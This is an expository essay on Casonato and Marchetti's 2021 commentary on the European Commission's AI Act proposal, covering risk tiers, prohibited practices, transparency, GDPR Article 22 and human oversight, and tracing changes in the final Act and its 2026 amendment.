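# Carlo Casonato and Barbara Marchetti's 2021 commentary on the European Commission's AI Act proposal

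## The commentary and the draft law it examined

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft, known as the proposal, on 21 April 2021. Two Italian law professors, Casonato and Marchetti (2021), examined it from its legal form to its penalties in *Prime osservazioni sulla proposta di regolamento dell'Unione Europea* ("First observations on the proposal for a regulation of the European Union"). They found its overall balance reasonable but much of its wording imprecise.

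Carlo Casonato is a full professor of comparative constitutional law at the University of Trento, and Barbara Marchetti is a full professor of administrative law in the same faculty. The *BioLaw Journal*, an Italian review of law and the life sciences, put their article online on 24 August 2021. The final version followed on 29 September, on pages 415 to 437 of the journal's third issue of the year. The article went through double-blind peer review.

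Casonato and Marchetti planned the article together and divided the writing. Casonato wrote sections 2 and 3, on the legal form of the proposal and whom it binds, and sections 6.1 to 6.5, on how a system qualifies as high-risk and what its developer must then do. Marchetti wrote sections 4 and 5, on the risk categories and the prohibited practices, section 6.6, on the checks before sale, and sections 7 and 8, on governance and enforcement. They share authorship of sections 1 and 9, the introduction and the conclusion. The division follows their fields fairly closely. Casonato, a constitutional lawyer, wrote most of the material on transparency and human control, and Marchetti, an administrative lawyer, wrote most of the material on public authorities.

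In their joint introduction, Casonato and Marchetti contrast the proposal with the approaches of the United States and China, which they describe as promoting AI under either fragmentary or very light rules. In their view, a European law had to protect fundamental rights without stifling a field in which Europe expected €20 billion of investment. They call a law that does both *sostenibile* (sustainable), and they use the word as a question in the title of their conclusion.

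### A regulation resting on the internal market

The Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which binds people and companies directly in every member state. A directive, the usual alternative, sets a goal that each state writes into its own law, so the rules vary between states. Casonato compared the choice with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. He expected the framework to be "tendenzialmente rigido" (on the whole rigid) for the member states, with some discretion over penalties, codes of conduct, administrative arrangements and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited settings for testing new systems.

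The proposal's legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the EU to adopt measures for the working of its internal market. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the proposal, the European Commission justified this choice on trade grounds. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and divergent rules would split the market and leave both providers (those who develop an AI system and market it under their own name) and users (the organisations that use it) unsure which law applied to them. Much of the draft's structure fits this concern with trade. Like product safety law, it places the main duties on whoever puts the system on the market, requires a check before sale, and allows a system that passes to circulate throughout the EU.

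Casonato named only Article 114, the power to regulate the internal market, as the draft's legal basis. The Commission also relied on Article 16 of the same treaty, which concerns personal data, for the limits on police use of remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features). The omission is minor, though those limits were the part of the draft least related to trade in products.

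The proposal had a wide territorial reach. Under Article 2, it applied to providers who put systems on the EU market, wherever they were based, and to users inside the EU. It also applied to providers and users in other countries if people in the EU used the output of their systems. A Canadian company that ranked job applicants for an employer in Milan would fall under the law even if it had no office in Europe. Casonato called the drafting of this article rigorous and generous, and tied it to the aim of protecting people equally across the Union. The proposal applied the same rules to public bodies and companies, but excluded systems for exclusively military purposes.

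### The risk tiers

The proposal defined AI broadly, as software that pursues objectives set by humans and generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the environment it interacts with. An annex listed the techniques such software could use, from machine learning to logic-based and statistical methods. Casonato noted that some of these techniques have little in common. An expert system that follows fixed if-then rules differs greatly from a neural network in its autonomy and in the possibility of explaining its results. He saw the proposal's graded rules as a response to that variety.

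The Commission had considered other designs, including a voluntary labelling scheme and mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, reasoning that this would limit costs and still cover the systems most likely to do harm.

The number of risk tiers differs between the Commission's texts and within the commentary. The memorandum has three levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. The web page on which the Commission presented the draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), has four because it separates limited from minimal risk. In the commentary, Casonato gives three categories in section 2. Marchetti opens section 4 with four, "come detto" (as stated), but does not list them,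 and in section 5 she treats low and minimal risk as a single residual category. Her fourth category may be minimal risk, as on the Commission's web page, or it may be the practices that the proposal banned in principle but with exceptions. She distinguishes these practices from the absolute bans in her next sentence.

Sorted by legal consequence, there were four groups:

- The proposal prohibited certain practices, such as manipulating people through subliminal techniques in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
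- It admitted high-risk systems to the market only if they met set requirements and passed a conformity assessment, the check that comes before sale or use. Software that scores people's creditworthiness is an example.
- It attached a duty to inform to some other systems. People who talk to a chatbot, for instance, have to be able to know that it is a machine.
- It left everything else free, a spam filter for example, and encouraged providers to adopt codes of conduct voluntarily.

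As Marchetti observed, most AI applications on the European market fell outside the prohibited and high-risk groups. Most of the draft and most of the commentary nevertheless concern the high-risk group.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the proposal let a system into the high-risk tier in either of two ways.

The product route covered AI that was a safety component of a regulated product, or was itself such a product. Annex II listed the relevant product laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The product also had to require assessment by an independent body before sale, so AI in a product that the manufacturer could certify alone would not become high-risk by this route. Casonato's main text mentions only products already subject to conformity assessment. The condition about an independent body appears in his footnote, in a quotation from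 the memorandum.

Casonato also described Annex II as the list of products under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product safety law. This description fits machinery and toys, but cars and aircraft come under older sectoral laws. The proposal would not have applied directly to them, but the Commission would have had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors. The introduction to section 6, just before Casonato's part, mentions that the draft sometimes worked by amending sectoral laws, but he does not discuss this in his account of the product route.

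The listed-use route concerned stand-alone systems, meaning those that are not part of a regulated product, whose main risk is to fundamental rights. Annex III set out eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure such as road traffic, water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential public and private services
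- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Casonato went through the same areas, but his summary makes the high-risk tier look larger than it was. Annex III named only particular uses within each area, and the recitals (the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law) show that the Commission drew some fine distinctions. A system that helped a judge research the law and apply it to the facts was high-risk, but one that removed names from judgments before publication was not. Credit scoring was high-risk, except where a small provider built the system for its own use.

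His example of an essential public service is healthcare, but the proposal's recital on essential services covers public benefits, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services, and does not mention healthcare as a field. Medical AI would have been classed as high-risk mainly under the product rules, as a medical device or part of one.

Under both routes, whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose. Casonato followed the Commission closely on this, considering the specific aim and manner of use as well as the function the software performs. The same text-sorting program could be high-risk when an employer used it to sift job applications and unregulated when a shop used it to sort customer complaints. A high-risk system could also meet every requirement of the proposal and still be unlawful under data protection law or a national statute.

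### What the commentary left out of Article 52

Marchetti's account of the lower risk tiers departs from the draft. She wrote that Article 52 governed low-risk and minimal-risk systems, which she defined as all systems that were neither prohibited nor high-risk. She said these systems could circulate freely except where their features called for a duty of transparency. She gave two cases: chatbots whose artificial nature is not obvious, and deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video altered so that people, objects or places falsely seem authentic.

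Article 52 also covered emotion recognition systems, which infer people's feelings from bodily signals, and biometric categorisation systems, which use bodily data to assign people to groups, such as by sex or ethnic origin. Article 1 of the draft, in the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), lists both among the subjects of the transparency rules, and the memorandum adds that people must be told when a machine is used to recognise their emotions or characteristics. In the same month that the commentary went online, the digital rights organisation Access Now sent its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which has a chapter on the "inadequate definitions" of the two technologies in Articles 3 and 52.

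The memorandum may explain the gap. In the Italian version, the European Commission's *Proposta di regolamento del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio* (2021), its opening pages give only chatbots and deepfakes as examples of the duty to inform. Marchetti gives the same two examples, though it is a guess that she took them from there.

The omission matters more than the error in the number of tiers. Chatbots and deepfakes can deceive people about whether they are talking to a person or whether a picture is real. With emotion recognition, people may know that a machine is watching them and still object to what it infers. Someone who relied on the commentary alone would not learn that, for many uses of emotion recognition, the draft addressed this objection only by requiring notice.

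Marchetti defines the systems covered by Article 52 as those that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. That definition wrongly includes spam filters and most other ordinary software, on which the article imposed no duties and for which the draft offered only voluntary codes. It also overlooks the overlap between tiers, since high-risk systems could be subject to the article's duty to inform as well. Emotion detection by border authorities, for example, was on the high-risk list and was also covered by the transparency rules.

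### From the proposal to the amended Act

The proposal took three years to become law, and its rules apply in stages. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the main dates:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes the proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council, which represents the national governments, agrees its position.
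- 9 December 2023: the Council and the European Parliament reach a provisional agreement after three days of talks.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gives its final approval.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the prohibitions begin to apply.
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: most of the other rules begin to apply, among them the duties to inform, now in Article 50.
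- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products, whose list is now Annex I.

The European Parliament and Council set the last two dates in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It delayed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for AI in products by a year. The legislators' reasons were that the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and that the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late too.

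The amendment also narrowed the product route. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and AI that only assists the user or improves performance does not qualify. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which the Commission had used in 2021 as a standard example of a product under the draft. The Commission is to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

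Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a system is meant for public authorities, its providers and deployers (the Act's current term for users) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

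## Flexibility, legal certainty and the prohibited practices

Casonato and Marchetti want a sustainable law that strikes two balances. It must protect rights without disproportionately hindering development, and it must adapt as the technology changes while staying certain enough for people to plan around. They do not explain how much hindrance would be disproportionate or how much uncertainty is acceptable, so two readers could apply the standard to the same draft and disagree. The second balance is easier to check because the proposal had specific mechanisms for updating its rules and, in its list of prohibited practices, some very open wording.

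### Annexes, review and sandboxes

Casonato thought AI was hard to regulate because it changes fast enough to make any rule obsolete, and because the most advanced systems can behave in ways nobody can predict. He therefore welcomed the Commission's power to amend the annexes by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission could use this power to add high-risk uses that the list turned out to have missed.

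The Commission's power to amend Annex III was narrower than his account suggests. Under Article 7 of the proposal, it could add a use only if that use fell within one of the annex's eight existing areas and posed at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It could not add a ninth area to cover, for example, systems that steer what children watch online, which fit none of the eight. It also could not remove a use from the list, though the Act later gave it that power.

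Casonato and Marchetti also misdescribe who controls delegated acts. Casonato writes that committees assist the Commission under Article 74, and Marchetti adds that the Commission cannot act without a committee's favourable opinion. That procedure, which uses committees of national representatives, applies to implementing acts, which set uniform details for applying a law, such as the template for a monitoring plan. Article 73 gave control of delegated acts to the European Parliament and the Council. Either could block a measure within three months, extend that period by three months, or withdraw the power altogether. The technology law scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe the arrangement correctly in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The mistake weakens the commentary's own case for the annexes, because omitting the elected Parliament makes delegated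 acts look less accountable than they were.

The other mechanism Casonato describes is a general review five years after entry into force and every five years after that. He cites the proposal's explanatory memorandum and financial statement, but the memorandum counts five years from the date when the rules begin to apply, while the financial statement counts them from entry into force. The operative rule was Article 84, which required a report within three years of the date of application and every four years after that. Article 85 set the date of application two years after entry into force, so the first report would have been due five years after entry into force, as Casonato wrote. His five-year interval for later reviews does not match Article 84, and neither passage he cites sets an interval for them.

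He also did not mention that Article 84 required the Commission to consider every year whether the high-risk list needed changing. The omission helps his case, because he compares the proposal with a Canadian directive on automated decisions that is subject to review every six months, which makes a five-year wait look slow. The Canadian directive is a lighter instrument, though, and binds only federal government bodies.

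Casonato presents sandboxes as a source of evidence for the review. In these trials, national authorities would assess a new system's results, benefits and risks, and have it modified if necessary. The draft connected sandboxes to the review more loosely than he implies. Article 84 required the Commission to pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities and the penalties they had imposed, but did not mention sandboxes.

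### General-purpose AI as a test

In their joint conclusion, Casonato and Marchetti credit the proposal's balance with "una buona dose di resilienza" (a good dose of resilience). General-purpose AI models soon tested that resilience, because the proposal classified systems largely by their intended purpose. Article 3 defined this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A language model that drafts letters, summarises medical notes and sorts job applications has no single intended purpose.

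Amending the annexes would not have solved the problem. The Commission could have updated the list of AI techniques in Annex I, but that list already covered language models under machine learning. It could have added uses to Annex III, but the resulting duties would have fallen on whoever sold a system for those uses. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen. The Commission could not have used a delegated act to create a new set of duties for the company that trained the model.

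Parliament and the Council had to write those duties themselves. They were still negotiating the draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act they adopted has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content, and those with the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change that threshold by delegated act.

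Casonato's favoured device is therefore useful for changing a number or adding an item to a list once lawmakers have created the category, but it could not have created the category of general-purpose AI. If the proposal had already been law in 2022, the EU would have needed the full legislative procedure to add the chapter on general-purpose AI. Lawmakers could accommodate this technology mainly because the proposal was still a draft.

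### The four prohibitions

The Commission's delegated powers did not extend to Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. Only new legislation could change the list, so any flexibility had to come from its wording.

Two of the four bans concerned manipulation. One covered systems that distort behaviour through subliminal techniques, which work without a person's awareness. The other covered systems that do so by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both applied only where the system caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Marchetti calls these two bans absolute, presumably because Article 5 gave no exceptions to them, but the harm condition excluded a good deal of manipulation.

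The ban on social scoring covered public authorities, and anyone acting for them, that rated people's trustworthiness over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applied if the score led to unfavourable treatment that either occurred in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or was unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The last ban concerned police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as live facial recognition on street cameras. The proposal allowed it where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

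- looking for particular people who may be victims of crime, such as missing children
- averting a terrorist attack, or a serious danger to someone's life or safety that is both specific and imminent
- finding, identifying or prosecuting people suspected of certain offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years

The list of offences came from the law on the European arrest warrant and ran from terrorism and murder to fraud and product piracy. Police also had to weigh the harm of not using the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned.

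Marchetti wrote that each use required prior authorisation "in ogni caso" (in every case) from a court or an independent administrative authority. That was the general rule, but Article 5(3) let police begin without authorisation in a justified emergency and request it during or after the use. A state that wanted to use the exceptions also had to pass legislation, and it could choose which purposes and offences to include.

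### Marchetti's argument from vagueness

Marchetti's objection to Article 5 is about its wording. It has four steps:

1. The limits of the bans depend on open terms. Someone has to decide whether two contexts are really connected, whether a rating is proportionate to the conduct observed, and whether the harm at stake justifies facial recognition.
2. Open terms give discretion to the states and public authorities that apply them.
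3. Without a shared practice, authorities may use that discretion differently, so the law varies across the Union.
4. Divergent application increases litigation.

In their joint conclusion, Casonato and Marchetti extend the argument to the general clauses in many parts of the draft. They warn that these clauses would lead to "insostenibile" (unsustainable) litigation unless their interpretation is broadly uniform. Sustainability is their own standard for the draft, so vagueness is one way the draft could fail it.

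An invented case shows how the divergence could arise. Suppose a city uses statistical software to rank applicants for public housing by their likely reliability as tenants. The software counts unpaid parking fines from the past five years. One applicant owes €240 for four fines, drops from 40th place to 310th, and gets no flat that year. The city is a public authority and is plausibly rating trustworthiness from social behaviour. Whether the proposal prohibited the ranking would then depend on the context and on whether the treatment was proportionate.

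An authority in one state might reason that fines and rent are both debts to the city, so the contexts are related and past non-payment is a fair guide to future non-payment, and that the fines are only one factor among several. It would then find the system lawful, though possibly high-risk. An authority in a second state might find that the fines come from road traffic and have nothing to do with housing, and that a year without a home is out of proportion to a €240 debt. Either finding would be enough to prohibit the system. Both authorities would have applied the same words in good faith, and a company selling the software in both countries could not have known the answer beforehand.

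Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the same difficulty in the word "context". A broad reading could put credit card records and welfare support in the same context, since both involve flows of money, while a narrow one would limit a public authority to data from people's dealings with public authorities. They also report that a Commission official said in a briefing that software identifying children at risk would be out of context if it relied on insignificant or irrelevant conduct by the parents, such as a missed doctor's appointment or a divorce. By analogy, the parking fines look doubtful, although the official's example is not legally binding.

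The step from divergence to litigation is the weakest. People can challenge a score only if they know about it, and an applicant who is told that no flat is available may never learn that parking fines played a part. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also expected disputes over responsibility, with vendors blaming the authorities that used their systems and the authorities insisting that the score had not decided the matter. Vague bans may therefore produce fewer cases than Marchetti feared, while the differences between states go unnoticed. Litigation can also reduce the uncertainty, because national courts can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds every member state, although this takes years and requires somebody to sue.

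Some of the divergence under Article 5 was also deliberate, so clearer drafting would not have removed it. One state could authorise police use of biometrics for all the listed purposes and its neighbour for none.

### Critics of what the bans covered

Marchetti reports the harm condition in the manipulation bans without objecting to it, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider it the main defect. They define manipulation as covertly exploiting someone's vulnerability to serve one's own ends, which can succeed without causing physical or psychological injury. Harm may also build up gradually, with no single event serious enough to prove. They compare this with the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly looks at patterns of control as well as separate assaults. The draft covered harm to individuals but not to groups, and it required an intention to distort behaviour, which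 few vendors would admit.

Commission officials illustrated the manipulation bans with two examples, an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel longer than is safe and a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous games. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought both were almost fantastical. They also noted that EU consumer law already prohibited much of this conduct in commercial settings, and concluded that the bans might have little practical effect.

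More precise wording, which Marchetti's argument supports, would not answer this criticism, because a perfectly clear harm condition would still exclude harmless manipulation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest a remedy that would worsen the problem Marchetti raises, at least at first. They point to Canadian privacy law, which permits a company to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Because this test is open, it catches more misconduct but also leaves authorities room to disagree.

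The sharper criticism of the biometrics ban was also about scope. The ban did not cover identification from recorded footage, which the draft treated as a high-risk use, so police could still identify protesters after a demonstration if two people confirmed each match before anyone acted on it. It also did not cover uses outside law enforcement, which data protection law governed, and it let European companies sell abroad systems that police could not lawfully use at home. In a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. Such a ban would remove much of the discretion that worried Marchetti, since officials would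 have no exceptions to interpret, but it would also prevent police from using the technology to find a missing child. Her commentary, published online two months later, does not discuss the opinion.

### What the Act and the guidelines changed

The Act addresses several of these criticisms. Its bans on manipulation cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so, and extend to deceptive techniques and harm to groups. A recital adds that harm may accumulate over time. The harm need no longer be physical or psychological, but it must be "significant", another open term. The ban on social scoring now applies to companies as well as public authorities and no longer mentions trustworthiness. It keeps the tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment, so the two authorities in the housing case could still disagree.

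The legislators rejected a complete ban on real-time biometric identification by police. The European Parliament had voted for one in June 2023, but the final text keeps the exceptions and tightens them. Police who start using the technology in an emergency must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. When police are looking for a suspect, the offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the proposal. Member states still choose whether to permit the practice.

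The Act also added four prohibitions:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics such as political opinions or sexual orientation

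The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They give examples of permitted and prohibited systems. On social scoring, one prohibited example is a welfare agency that predicts benefit fraud from data with no apparent connection to fraud. The guidelines give authorities some of the common practice that Marchetti found missing, and the welfare example supports the stricter reading of the housing case. It does not decide that case, because a city could argue that unpaid fines are connected to unpaid rent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

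The 2026 amendment to the Act banned "nudification" apps, which generate nude images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month. It targets a recognisable kind of product, so it should leave authorities less to interpret than a test of "unrelated contexts" does. But it needed an act of Parliament and Council, since the Commission still cannot extend Article 5 by itself. The bans remain the least flexible part of the Act, and there is a good case for keeping them so for practices that can seriously damage people's rights.

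### The charge of over-regulation

Other critics thought the draft failed the other half of the sustainability standard because it obstructed development too much. Patrick Glauner, who teaches AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, argued this in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2022), a chapter based on evidence he gave to a joint session of German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021. He thought existing laws for sectors such as healthcare and aviation were enough, except for a few new uses, and that the draft defined AI so broadly that it covered any program that calculates an average. He compared the documentation, registration and reporting duties to those for nuclear power plants, and argued that they would make AI in safety-critical fields almost impossible to develop in the EU. He also argued that large American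 and Chinese companies could afford to comply and would gain ground on European ones.

His point about the definition was fair, and the Act replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on a system's capacity to infer. But the consequences were smaller than he claimed. A program that calculated averages might count as AI under the draft, but it carried no obligations unless it had a prohibited or high-risk use, or one subject to a duty to inform. The comparison with nuclear plants is also hard to reconcile with the European Commission's cost estimates. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification a further €3,000 to €7,500, in total between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission had an interest in producing a low estimate, but even several times that amount would not make such systems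 impossible to build.

Glauner shared Marchetti's complaint that Article 5 was uncertain and wanted the law to name specific prohibited uses. He feared that the ban on subliminal manipulation could reach even an ordinary search engine if its database was unrepresentative. That reading overlooks the requirements of a subliminal technique and likely harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, doubted that the manipulation bans would catch much at all. Such wide disagreement among informed readers is still good evidence for the first step of Marchetti's argument.

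The dispute over the burden continued after the Act became law, but it moved away from the bans. Casonato (2025) described the two camps in *AI Act*, his introduction to a *BioLaw Journal* forum on the law. Companies including Meta, Google, Siemens and Spotify had criticised the European framework in an open letter, and critics called it fragmented and uncertain. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had asked for a suspension of the high-risk rules, which the 2026 amendment has since postponed. Casonato noted that these critics did not dispute the rules on unacceptable systems. In the other camp, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio supported the Act and held that its requirements were not disproportionate, even technically.

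Casonato did not take a side in the introduction. Most of the forum's contributors thought regulation important, but their views of the Act ranged from largely favourable to opposed. Specialists in the same field sometimes disagreed with one another and agreed with people from different disciplines.

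## Transparency and human oversight

Marchetti objected to the open-ended terms in the list of bans, but Casonato defended an equally open-ended term in the rules for high-risk systems because he thought a stricter one would be technically impossible to meet. He also wanted people affected by a decision to have a right to know its basic logic, and human supervisors to have enough training to disagree with a system's output.

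The requirements for high-risk systems began with risk management. The provider had to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. Its training and test data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. It had to keep technical documentation up to date and build in automatic logs, which Casonato compares to a ship's logbook. The system also had to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission considered these duties strictly necessary to reduce risks that other laws did not cover. Casonato did not raise the objection that no large dataset is free of errors. In *Unlocking the Synergy* (2023), a paper on AI and human rights, he noted that the European Parliament had later softened the wording to data "appropriately vetted for errors". He added that accurate data would not solve the problem of discrimination,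 since a statistical system can draw a discriminatory conclusion from true figures.

### The black box

People can see what goes into a black box and what comes out, but in practice they cannot trace how one leads to the other. Casonato attributes the problem to machine learning, especially neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of multiplication and addition, using numbers set during training. An engineer can read every number and still not know why the network scored one application lower than another, because no single number stands for a reason. Casonato's 2023 example, ChatGPT, had 175 billion of these numbers by his count.

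Casonato's main concern is legitimacy. If nobody can follow the steps that led to a decision, nobody can check whether the reasons behind it were sound. An official who refuses a licence and a doctor who makes a diagnosis should both be able to explain their reasons. In 2023 he added the practical point that an error is hard to correct when nobody can find where the system went wrong.

Article 13 of the proposal required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent". Casonato admits that the phrase may seem vague, but argues that complete transparency would have been unsustainable because the technology does not allow it. He also points to the minimum content that the draft prescribed for providers' instructions, including the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any circumstances that might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. He lists the characteristics of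 the training data as another compulsory item, though the draft required them only "when appropriate".

Casonato's argument from technical impossibility works for a large neural network but is weaker for simpler software. Some credit scores, for example, come from a formula that adds points for a handful of facts. The company that owns the formula could disclose all of it. If it refuses, the obstacle is commercial secrecy, which a law can override.

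The phrase was also less open-ended than his quotation suggests. Article 13 required enough transparency for users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. An inspector could test this by checking whether staff at the organisation that bought the software read its scores correctly. The article was meant to help the organisations that ran the system, since they were the "users" it referred to.

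### Instructions for the user, reasons for the person affected

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that recommends which applications to refuse. Article 13 entitled the agency to instructions, which might include test results showing that the software matched experienced officials in 95 per cent of cases and did worse with self-employed applicants. This information is useful to the agency, but an applicant who is refused needs to know why, for example that the software counted a single insurance payment as monthly income, so that she can correct the mistake.

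Article 13 of the proposal did not entitle people to know the logic behind decisions made about them. Casonato therefore suggests a right for people subject to a decision that is "anche parzialmente automatizzata" (even partly automated) to know at least its "logica di fondo" (basic logic). He argues that without this, no one could check the reasons behind the output. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, a provision that his pages on transparency do not mention. His proposal's main addition is to cover partly automated decisions, such as those that software recommends and an official signs.

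Casonato thought the law already went further for courts. Article 111 of the Italian Constitution requires reasons for every judicial decision, so an AI-assisted ruling that gave no reasons would automatically be unlawful. But this requirement cannot ensure that the stated reasons are the real ones. A judge could accept a high risk score and then write a conventional paragraph about the defendant's record.

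Casonato presents the transparency requirement as following Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whose six-monthly reviews he had also cited. The comparison obscures the difference between users and affected people. The passage he quotes from the directive requires "a meaningful explanation to affected individuals", whereas Article 13 required instructions for the organisation using the system. The directive was therefore a better model for the right Casonato wanted than for Article 13. The Canadian duties also increased with the stakes. The other passage he quotes, on explaining "common decision results", applied to the lowest of four impact levels, where a page of frequently asked questions could be enough. At the two highest levels, the public body had to send an explanation with every refusal, and a human had to make the final decision.

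### Explanations under the Act and the GDPR

Article 86 of the Act now contains a right similar to Casonato's. It lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies when a human made the decision based on the system's output, so it covers the partly automated decisions that concerned Casonato.

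In other respects, Article 86 is narrower than Casonato's proposal. It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure, so it excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose diagnosis came from an AI medical device usually couldn't use it to get an explanation, although medicine is one of Casonato's main examples. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which may reveal little about the software's logic. The benefits agency could write that the applicant's income exceeded the limit and that software had helped to calculate it, and she would still have to work out that the insurance payment was the problem.

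The GDPR also gives people a stronger right to an explanation than it seemed to in 2021, because of the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, since few people could understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

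The judgment supports Casonato's belief in a workable middle way between full transparency and none. A company can change one input, run the system again and report what happens, without tracing the steps inside a neural network. If the applicant's benefit is restored when the insurance payment is removed, she knows that the payment made the difference. The method does not show whether the payment should have counted, so she would still need grounds to argue that it was not income.

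### Article 22 of the GDPR

Casonato's second theme is human control, on which he reports two views. Some people want to limit machines only while they remain opaque and prone to error. Others think that medicine, justice and similar functions need a human who takes responsibility, however good the machine becomes. He places Article 22 of the GDPR within the second view. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

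Casonato thinks two exceptions severely weaken this right. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person has explicitly consented. He considers consent the worse of the two because people routinely accept the terms of internet services without reading them, which he calls "blind consent". Someone applying for an online loan may agree to automated assessment because they cannot continue the application otherwise.

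He leaves out a third exception, for decisions authorised by EU or national law, which is the most relevant one for a benefits agency. He also omits the safeguards attached to the contract and consent exceptions. Even after consenting, a person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. But these safeguards depend on the quality of the human review, as does whether a decision counts as "solely" automated. An organisation could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

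### What a supervisor had to be able to do

Casonato welcomed Article 14 of the proposal because it spelled out what effective oversight involves. Providers had to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them could, as appropriate to the circumstances:

- understand the system's capacities and limits fully, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without examining it
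- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, for instance with a stop button

The proposal also required two people to confirm each match made by remote biometric identification. The final Act requires them to do so separately, which makes it harder for the second person to copy the first. It also lets EU or national law waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where that law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can do serious harm.

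Casonato found the points on automation bias and overriding especially realistic. He calls the underlying entitlement "un diritto all'umanità nella decisione" (a right to humanity in the decision). He warns that without practical measures this right would remain a dead letter, as he fears Article 22 has.

### The herd effect and 200 refusals

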